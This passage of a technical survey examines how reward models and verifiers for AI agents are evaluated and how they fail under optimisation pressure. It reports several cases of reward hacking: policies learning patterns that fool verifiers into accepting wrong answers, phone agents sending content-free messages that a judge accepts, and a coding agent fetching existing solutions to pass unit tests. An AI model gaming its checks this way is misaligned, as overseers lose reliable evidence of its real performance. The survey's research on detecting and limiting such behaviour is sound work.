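In a simple model of selection, a verifier's score is a proposal's true value plus a random error. Suppose both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This verifier ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If a system picks the highest-scoring of eight proposals, the winner's score will average 2.0 but its true value only 1.0. Selection still helps, since the average proposal has a true value of 0, but the score overstates the winner's value.

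The verifier is also less accurate among the proposals it rates highly, because their scores are close together. Among the top tenth of proposals, it ranks only about 61% of pairs correctly. An agent that learned to produce only such proposals would make the verifier look much less accurate, even without exploiting a flaw. A fall from 75% to 61% is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, while a fall below 50% is much stronger, because random errors of this kind can't produce it.

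### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised more strongly for a high score. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement as the true reward, and trained other reward models to imitate it. Then they optimised policies against the imitations and tracked the true reward.

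They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence, which is zero if the policy's outputs have the same probabilities as at the start and grows as they diverge. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results, the gain in true reward is

best-of-N: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the imitation's own score keeps rising. With best-of-N, the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning therefore loses its gains more slowly for a given distance, but it can also go much further. Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts gives a KL divergence of only 5.9, and training has no such limit.

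Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but their true reward peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher imitation score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the true reward. A KL penalty did prevent a decline for the phone agents in the section on accumulating errors, perhaps because it kept them from moving past the peak.

The same curve appears in methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

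A held-out test can predict how such a curve starts. The most efficient small change to a policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, exp(*λ* × score). For small *λ*, this raises the true reward by *λ* times the covariance of score and true reward. The KL divergence is *λ*² times half the variance of the score. Eliminating *λ* gives

gain in true reward ≈ √2 × *ρ* × *σ* × *d*,

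where *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the true reward on one task, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward. An evaluator can estimate both from labelled outputs of the starting policy. (The fitted formula for reinforcement learning doesn't apply to changes this small, since its slope at zero is infinite.)

But the test can't show where the curve will peak, because the peak depends on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. The peak also depends on how much labelled data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given number of labelled comparisons.

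### A frozen verifier that fell below chance

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a verifier losing accuracy during training. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how another language model is trained, such as a different optimiser. A proposal's true value is how much it lowers the resulting model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. Measuring this requires training the model, which can take 45 GPU-hours, so testing every proposal in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost over $16 million.

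They used a verifier instead. A frozen copy of GPT-6-sol reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts the gain from each new proposal, and this prediction provides most of the reward. Lin and colleagues split the policy's true performance into two parts:

average true gain = average predicted gain + average of (true gain − predicted gain).

The last term is the verifier's bias on the current policy's proposals. Training raises the predicted gain without measuring this bias. If the predicted gain rises by 2 and the bias falls by 2, the reward increases even though the proposals are no better.

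The researchers compared this frozen setup with a method they call LM2LM. Three times during training, they ran real experiments on the proposals that the verifier rated highest and added the results to its records. They added a fourth round when they extended training to 128 steps. The language model inside the verifier never changed. To measure accuracy, they ran the policy's proposals for 60 held-out cases and compared only proposals for the same case:

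| | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 72% | 37% | 61% |
| Proposals pushed in the right direction | 78% | 43% | 62% |

With fixed records, the verifier ended up worse than chance, and training encouraged proposals that were below average for their group. By step 96, the verifier overestimated the policy's proposals by about 2.0 on a scale from −6 to 6. With updated records, the overestimate was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128.

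Some of these differences are noise. At step 16, neither version had received any new records, yet one pushed 78% of proposals in the right direction and the other 68%, so a ten-point gap can arise by chance. The gap between 37% and 61% is much larger, and a comparison using the same proposals supports it. On the proposals that the LM2LM policy made at step 128, the verifier ranked 44% of pairs correctly with the original 100 records and 61% with the updated records.

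After step 16, the LM2LM policy was no longer training against the original records, so it had little opportunity to exploit their gaps. Most of the decline from 72% to 44% therefore seems to have come from the policy moving on to proposals that the old records didn't cover.

### How accuracy can fall below 50%

A verifier that overrates just one kind of change can become much less accurate as the agent adapts. Suppose a verifier always scores one harmful kind of change above everything else, and ranks all other pairs correctly 72% of the time. If that kind makes up 5% of proposals, the verifier's accuracy is 65%. If training the agent raises that share to half, accuracy drops to 36%, because the verifier misranks every pair with exactly one harmful proposal, and half of all pairs are now of that type.

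If the share reaches 90%, accuracy recovers to 59%, because most pairs then contain two harmful proposals. Measured accuracy can therefore improve while the agent's work gets worse, so an evaluator also needs to track the true results.

Lin and colleagues describe a proposed change to how much text a small model called NanoChat processes between updates. The original records had no example of this change, and the verifier predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, when the true value was about −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, the change grew from 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. LM2LM instead tested seven such proposals in its first round, and five made the model worse. The verifier's prediction then dropped to −1.66, and by step 64 the change made up only 8% of proposals.

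### Which proposals to test

LM2LM used 200 real experiments in its main results, 100 at the start and 100 during training. The researchers tried two other ways to choose the second hundred. These are the average gains of the final policy's proposals for conventional language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| The other 100 experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.06 |
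| Random extra records, all added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

On-policy data alone did not help, since random proposals from the current policy gave a worse result than a fixed set of records. How the proposals were chosen therefore mattered more than how recent they were. The published intervals reflect variation between test cases but not between training runs, so the exact ranking could be partly due to chance, although the case studies suggest reasons for it.

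Testing random proposals can miss an overrated idea while training is reinforcing it. The first random round included none of the harmful NanoChat changes, so the verifier kept rewarding them until the second round, after step 40. The policy took time to respond to the corrected reward, and the share of harmful changes peaked at 80% at step 48 before it fell. Random testing also added a misleading record, because one change to another model, OLMo, happened to work well on its training task. The verifier began to reward that change, and it grew to 53% of the policy's held-out OLMo proposals, where it made the model worse on average.

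Testing the top-rated proposals focuses the experiments on the errors that training is about to reinforce. Like DAgger, this method collects labels on cases that the current policy reaches, but only a few dozen at a time. It can't correct the verifier's low ratings of good ideas, because it never tests those ideas. If every promising idea started with a low rating, the method would probably stall.

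Training worked even though the verifier ranked only 61% to 69% of pairs correctly throughout. The policy's average gain rose from −7.94 before training to 17.06.

### Accurate verifiers that training exploited

Huang and colleagues found that improving a verifier's static accuracy could make training worse. They combined the rule-based maths verifier with a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, then used each combination to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The first two columns of figures describe the small model's performance on answers the rules had not accepted. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on six maths benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

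| Verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | | | 55.0 |
| Rules and an untuned model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules and a model fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned model was better on both static measures, but most of the gain from adding a model disappeared. A difference of 1.7 points could be partly chance. Comparing training rewards with separate verdicts from GPT-4o gives stronger evidence. In some runs the two diverged because the policy had learned to include patterns that made the verifier accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report that some fine-tuned verifiers were easier to exploit than untuned ones, despite their higher accuracy.

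They then attacked the verifiers by adding meaningless text to wrong answers. Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was easy to fool, whether or not it had been fine-tuned. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation. An ordinary held-out set contains honest attempts at the problem, so the two types can have similar accuracy on it but behave very differently in training.

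Agents also exploited an early version of the verifier in Meta's simulated phone environment during reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, it learned to send messages that had no useful content but that the verifier's language model accepted. The Meta team then added a style check, which stopped the exploit. The verifier's 98% agreement with human labels, measured on 450 runs, does not describe that early version, so this case doesn't show that agents exploited a verifier with that accuracy.

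The 98% figure appears to describe the version with that check, so it isn't evidence that training defeated a verifier with 98% accuracy. It also doesn't show that the new version is safe to train against, because the 450 runs came from existing models attempting the tasks, and a policy under training might find something that none of them tried. The team also tested the verifier on altered copies of correct runs, but acknowledged that such tests catch only the behaviour their designers anticipate.

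### Revising the verifier as the agent improves

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy grows more capable. In the paper's main experiment, the team trained a coding agent with unit tests as the reward. The tests check only the final code, so an agent can pass by finding an existing solution instead of working one out.

The team had already closed several of these shortcuts by removing information from the agent's environment. On the training tasks, most of the remaining shortcuts had below-average pass rates, but runs that retrieved a solution from elsewhere passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Only 4% of runs did this, but reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common.

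The team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's commands and network use against a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines runs by the current policy, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. It looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list. These are the averages for the trained agents on three versions of SWE-bench:

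| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Late in training, the agent trained without the monitor still had a high pass rate, but its rate of legitimate passes had fallen sharply. Anyone who compared only the pass rates would have chosen this agent.

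The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The team used the same monitor during the agent's training and to judge which passes were legitimate, so any shortcut it missed counts as a success. They compared the updated monitor only with no monitor, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fixed list would have achieved.

The paper reports a related result for web design, where changing what the verifier examines made it harder to exploit. Agents trained with judges that read the code and looked at screenshots wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Agents trained with a judge that operated the page in a browser did better on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

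### When a fixed verifier holds up

A verifier that computes the true criterion exactly has no errors to exploit, however capable the agent becomes, so the Qwen team's claim is too strong as a general rule. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, give an example from a simulated task in which a program pushes a block onto a target. Their judge calculated the overlap between the block and the target from their visible positions, which is exactly how the task is scored. The remaining failures came from not finding better programs.

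Their other experiment used an imperfect judge of an agent that shops in a simulated online store. A language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's code to predict known rewards on clothing tasks. The researchers then froze this evolved judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to the agent's program on other products. For comparison, they ran the same search with a judge that followed a fixed rubric. The table gives each judge's average error on a reward scale from 0 to 1:

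| Runs scored | Fixed-rubric judge | Evolved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out clothing tasks | 0.158 | 0.117 |
| Other products, programs guided by the fixed-rubric judge | 0.225 | 0.168 |
| Other products, programs guided by the evolved judge | 0.224 | 0.184 |

The evolved judge's error grew by 0.051 when the products and programs changed, and by another 0.016 on runs that its own guidance had produced. The fixed-rubric judge was about equally accurate on both sets of runs, so the second set was not simply harder to judge. The extra 0.016 probably comes from searching for programs that the evolved judge scored highly.

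Despite this effect, the evolved judge picked the best program in each of the five searches. Teng and colleagues compared programs by their average score over 500 tasks, so many errors on individual runs cancelled out. The judge gave the winners an average score of 0.75, slightly below their true reward of 0.78. A search through 41 programs puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than thousands of training updates do.

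The judge did overrate complete failures, and stronger optimization pressure might expose this flaw. In a separate comparison, it gave an average score of 0.40 to 15 runs that had earned no reward. Such runs were rare in that sample, so they hardly affected the judge's average error, but training could make them common if the judge scored them highly enough.

A frozen verifier can also remain accurate during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues froze the maths critic whose within-problem accuracy they had measured and used it as the only reward. Over 310 steps, its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not decline significantly. The resulting policy scored 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with true labels and 40.0% for their shared starting policy.

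This was an easy case for two reasons. The critic had learned from about 560,000 labelled attempts by earlier versions of the same policy, whereas the verifier of Lin and colleagues began with 100 records. The policy also had little left to gain from this training. Even true labels added less than two points, so the policy probably didn't move far from the attempts the critic had learned from.

The form of the reward also affected solution length. The critic tends to give longer solutions lower scores even when they are right. When the researchers used its raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps. They then corrected the score for length and converted it to pass or fail, so scoring further above the threshold earned no extra reward. With this reward, the length stayed within 13% of its starting value.

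Using the corrected score without a threshold gave mixed results. One policy briefly reached 29.2% on a competition benchmark, above the 25.0% peak with true labels, but then lost the gain. The critic's AUROC fell by only 0.01 per 100 steps during that run, so monitoring it would have given little warning.

The same critic failed when the researchers limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of attempts then finished, and 21% of those the critic accepted were correct. The share of problems the policy solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy on validation problems with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

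## Across many verifiers, do better benchmark scores go with better results in use?

Most of the experiments so far compared only a few verifiers. Several groups have scored a larger number on a benchmark, put each one to use, and calculated the correlation between the scores and the results. A correlation of 1 means the results rise in an exact straight line with the scores, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward models that score single responses, and very little concerns agents that work in many steps.

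Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in an artificial setting where the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data but reversed a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each copy, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising for the copy by the gain from optimising for the true reward. The copy's accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO training. Reward models with about the same accuracy could still produce policies that performed quite differently.

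Two other studies from that year gave reason to doubt RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark for reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine leading reward models to label training data for nine copies of a small language model. They trained the copies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the copies' responses. Accuracy on a new set of human preferences correlated with the votes at 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

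*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which one model usually writes both the right and the wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.55 with PPO results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but the test included only four reward models.

### Best-of-N and training give different answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. On most prompts, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. They then had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the other seven.

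That is strong evidence for best-of-N, though under favourable conditions. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses from those models were right, so the reward models had few wrong ones to reject.

For training, they used 17 reward models, each as the reward for a PPO run that started from the same Tulu model. Three of the 17 were bad on purpose, because the team had reversed preferences in their training data. Five others were mismatched with the policy. Three of these came from a different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two had learned only from preferences on a different set of prompts. The published scores give these correlations with the benchmark:

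| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the three bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the good, well-matched ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The 0.72 for training depends entirely on the three deliberately bad reward models. Without them, a higher benchmark score went with a worse trained policy, mainly because the mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmark but produced poor policies. The reward model that scored highest of the 17 on the benchmark, at 72.6, was also the best at best-of-N, but the policy trained with it averaged 54.5 on nine tests, hardly better than the 54.1 it started from. A policy trained with one of the deliberately bad reward models, which scored 41.4 on the benchmark, reached 56.4.

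Among the nine good, well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to training. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7.

### Why a correlation can vanish among good verifiers

A correlation usually shrinks when the verifiers being compared are close in quality. Here are eight imaginary reward models, with the success rate of an agent trained on each:

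| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Agent's success rate | 37% | 45% | 45% | 53% | 59% | 63% | 57% | 61% |

I made these figures by assuming that each extra benchmark point adds half a point of success, and that everything else about a reward model shifts the result by up to 3.5 points. The correlation is 0.97 across all eight models but zero among the best four, E to H. An extra benchmark point adds as much success for these four as for the others, but their scores differ by only six points. That adds only three points of success, which the other differences between the models hide.

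This effect is called restriction of range. A team could safely use the benchmark to avoid A, B and C, but it wouldn't help them choose among the best four, which is the choice teams usually face.

RewardBench may also have looked like a worse predictor than it was because Frick and colleagues picked high performers on it for their experiment, which narrowed the range of its scores. Their selection didn't narrow the range of scores on their own benchmark in the same way.

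The range of benchmark scores doesn't fully explain the results of Malik and colleagues, because 18.7 points is a wide range. If we leave out the mismatched models and the worst one, each extra benchmark point went with about 0.13 more points in the trained policy's score. At that rate, the best of the nine should have beaten the worst by about 2.5 points, but the trend among them was flat. Beyond a certain quality, a better reward model seems to have stopped improving this policy on these tests. Malik and colleagues also report each policy's best checkpoint over a range of training settings, which may have helped the weaker reward models catch up.

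### Matching the benchmark and the reward model to the policy

The effect of a reward model's starting model is clearest in runs that differ in nothing else, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. In these runs, a reward model built on the Tulu model led to a policy score of 60.4. Two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to scores of 54.5 and 55.8, although both had higher benchmark scores and did better at best-of-N. The Tulu model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base version of Llama.

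The reason is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own family of models, so a mismatched one might shift the policy towards another model's style. They didn't test that explanation. The gap remained when they repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, instead of downloading that reward model itself.

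The topic of the benchmark matters too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of questions about ten cultures, in ten languages. They used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with GRPO, then tested the policies on similar questions. The correlation between the reward models' scores on this benchmark and the policies' results was above 0.77. For scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the general-purpose RewardBench, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. The contrast was similar when 20 reward models each chose among 16 responses.

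The 17 reward models also had various starting models, so mixing starting models doesn't always eliminate the correlation. One reason for caution is that GPT-4o helped write and check the benchmark and also graded the responses on two of the three final tests. A reward model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would do well on both the benchmark and those two tests.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy measured on the same topic as the prompts was a better predictor of results for best-of-N, but not for PPO. For best-of-N on maths prompts, results correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths and 0.24 with accuracy on code. For PPO on maths prompts, the correlation with maths accuracy was 0.15, lower than the correlation with accuracy on safety prompts. They suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

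Rewriting more of the benchmark's prompts to differ from the training prompts also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO. Razin and colleagues avoid this mismatch by measuring accuracy on the training prompts. But using responses generated by the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the correlations that Wen and colleagues measured. Matching a benchmark's prompts to those used in training may therefore help more than matching the source of its responses.

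### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and wants support. One reply is kind and uses a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first because of its list is scored as correct, but a policy trained on that judge's rewards learns to write lists.

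Lai and colleagues compared two LLM judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored almost the same on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B agreed with the human choice on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

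Gemini-3-Pro checked the reasons by writing a reference explanation for each pair and then deciding whether the judge's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. It correlated much more strongly with the trained policies' results than plain accuracy did.

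The published correlations appear to rest on seven judges, and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. The scores of the other six give quite different figures:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 7 judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, 7 judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Human preferences from Frick and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

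Most of the apparent failure of plain accuracy comes from one judge. That failure was real, and checking the reasons would have given warning of it. But for the other six judges, plain accuracy also predicted results in use fairly well, and six judges are too few to show which measure is better.

The training experiments give more direct support. Lai and colleagues trained two versions each of an 8-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter judge. One version was rewarded for correct verdicts, the other only when its reasons were also right. Policies trained with the second version had higher average scores across eight tests, at 59.7 versus 57.6 with the smaller judge and 61.7 versus 59.4 with the larger.

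Higher fidelity didn't always go with a better policy. Training the larger judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with that judge did slightly better than the one trained with the original judge.

### How much six or nine verifiers can show

One reward model has a similar influence in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In each pair of responses in this benchmark, both are good in general, but only one meets the particular user's needs. *Personalized RewardBench* compares benchmark scores with results in use for six reward models. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

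InternLM2-1.8B ranked last of the six on the benchmark, with an average accuracy of 54%, but second in both uses. Without it, the rank correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor. They point to narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy, which come from about a thousand pairs per topic, but using more pairs wouldn't show how the correlation would change with six other reward models. They also report that the benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-N on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, but a random order of six models would average about 0.70 on that measure.

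The PPO results also show that a ranking can be a poor guide to whether training helps. The starting policy met about 14% of the users' criteria. Training with InternLM2-1.8B raised this to 33%, while training with InternLM2-20B, which was right on 66% of benchmark pairs, lowered it to 8%.

The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the main correlations. Each interval is based only on the correlation and the number of verifiers, assuming the verifiers in each study are independent. Many reward models are variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

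| Study | Use | Verifiers | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 17 | above 0.77 | lower end at least 0.46 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
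| Lai and colleagues, fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-N | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The small studies have such wide intervals that most of their results are compatible with one another. For example, a correlation of 0.6 would fit every row except the fidelity score and Malik and colleagues' best-of-N result.

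The same formula would make the results of the two remaining studies look too certain. The 90 comparisons by Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for their correlation of 0.55, which implies about 12 data points, probably four reward models on three kinds of task. With so few reward models, the difference between 0.55 and RewardBench's 0.21 could easily be chance, although Liu and colleagues present their benchmark as an improvement on RewardBench.

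### What an average leaves out

An average score can hide one weak area. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs about chat, code and safety, but on only 40% of pairs about maths. It averages 77.5%, slightly higher than a reward model that scores 76% in every area. But in training, the first model would push the policy towards wrong answers in maths.

Frick and colleagues looked for this effect by giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. The correlation with people's votes rose from 0.77 to 0.80. This fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever its reward model judges worst, but with nine models, a rise that small is well within the noise. They also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best measure probably looks better than it would on new reward models.

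Their other measures differed widely in how well they correlated with the results of training. One measure was how well the totals of a reward model's verdicts over many responses reproduced people's ranking of 20 language models. It had almost no correlation with the results of training, while accuracy on individual pairs had the highest correlation. Mistakes on individual responses partly cancel out in such totals, as they did for the shopping-agent judge, but training uses the individual verdicts.

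How well a test predicts results also depends on the quality of the responses it compares. Wen and colleagues found that tests comparing middling responses with poor ones correlated best with best-of-N results, while tests comparing very good responses with middling ones were better at predicting PPO results. PPO moves the policy further, so more of the responses the reward model scores during training are good.

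### How far this applies to agents

None of these comparisons used a verifier to interrupt an agent or send its work back for revision, so there is no correlation across many verifiers to report for those uses. The evidence on training agents is also thin, because the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues compared only three LLM judges as sources of reward, and the best-documented contrast in the SWE-RM study was between only two early verifiers.

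The best-of-N result is the most likely to carry over to agents, because the verifier still compares finished attempts at one task. But a verifier of agents has to read a long record or inspect what the agent changed, and a benchmark of short responses tests neither skill. When a critic interrupts an agent, the outcome also depends on how the agent reacts, which even a perfect ranking of critics by accuracy would leave out.

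## How can a verifier be tested under the conditions in which it will be used?

Tests of a verifier range from a few minutes of offline checks to thousands of agent runs. Quick tests can reveal that a verifier is broken, though not that it helps, so it makes sense to run them first and move on to the slower tests only if the verifier passes.

### Cases whose correct verdict is known in advance

An evaluator can test a verifier without paying for labels by making small changes to an answer known to be right. The verifier should accept the changed answer if it still means the same thing and reject it if the change made it wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used this method to test four programs that compare a maths answer with a reference answer. The changes included adding a full stop, turning a fraction into a decimal and adding 1 to a whole number.

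The test produced 307,420 verdicts. The programs accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of correct variants in the forms that each is supposed to handle. Those forms differ by program, so the rates cover different sets of variants. On the full set, the published counts give acceptance rates of 42% to 87%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half the variants. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Xin considers these errors largely trivial to fix.

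One verifier program allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. Its average error rate on these answers was 16% because 16% of the test answers were 10,000 or more. On other tasks, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the answers were that large.

Constructed variants locate a fault, but the evaluator needs real answers to see how often an agent will trigger it. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to problems from a large maths data set and found that wrong rejections affected more than 38% of the answers.

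The same idea works for office documents. *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), by Shi, Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, describes 603 verifier programs written by coding models, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the document for each of 38 tasks, and none of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 caught the error, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Those 13 need a rule that fails the document if the main figure is wrong, and the 25 that missed the error need a check that catches it.

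Two other tests take very little effort. One is to submit the same work several times. Shi and colleagues gave their LLM judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. The other is to submit work known to be perfect. The judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that extracted the text had left out the charts. With the charts included, the score was 0.98.

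### Near misses

Failures that look like successes are harder to construct. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, had people write pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the two recordings gives competent work that doesn't meet the request, such as a logo with a pentagon where the instruction specified a triangle. Apart from a subset reserved for development, the benchmark has 1,211 items, divided into a simple set of 683 and a hard set of 528 according to how often three other models misjudged them. These are the results of three judges, in percent:

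| Judge | Simple set, balanced accuracy | Hard set, balanced accuracy | Hard set, correct runs accepted | Hard set, failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole run | 96.0 | 77.6 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 94.6 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 92.6 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.5 was the worst of these three on the simple set and the best on the hard one, so a team that tested only on simple cases would have ranked them wrongly for hard ones. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Qwen, because a Qwen model was one of the three used to pick the hard items. Mislabelled items would also tend to end up in the hard set. Because people made the recordings, the benchmark contains few of the failures typical of agents, such as claiming to have saved a file that was never saved.

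A verifier's accuracy can fall more when the wrong programs are nearly correct than when stronger models write the programs. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested whether verifiers could pick the one correct program from two to five written by the same model. They trained the verifiers on easy comparisons between programs by weak models, then changed one condition at a time in testing. Their best 14-billion-parameter verifier chose correctly 88% of the time under the original conditions and 84% of the time when stronger models had written the programs. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, it chose correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 32% for guessing.

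### Verifiers that may abstain

Testing a verifier that can abstain requires measuring at least how often it decides and how often its decisions are right. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a verifier for agents that operate computers. After a run ends, the verifier explores the files, databases and screen, lists the task's requirements, and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. It abstains if a necessary requirement remains unknown and none is unmet.

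On live Android tasks, it decided 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those. If every abstention counts as a rejection, its accuracy is 90.5%, with about 12 of those percentage points coming from abstentions on runs that had failed. An evaluator should count abstentions as the system will treat them. A best-of-N system can skip an undecided attempt with little loss, but a revision loop that treats abstentions as rejections can send finished work back to the agent.

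Reporting accuracy only on the runs a verifier decides would also be misleading, since a verifier can raise that figure by deciding only easy cases. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers written by one coding tool agreed best with the official labels on the candidates they judged, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they returned no verdict on 67 of 189 candidates, and counting those as errors lowered the score to 0.05.

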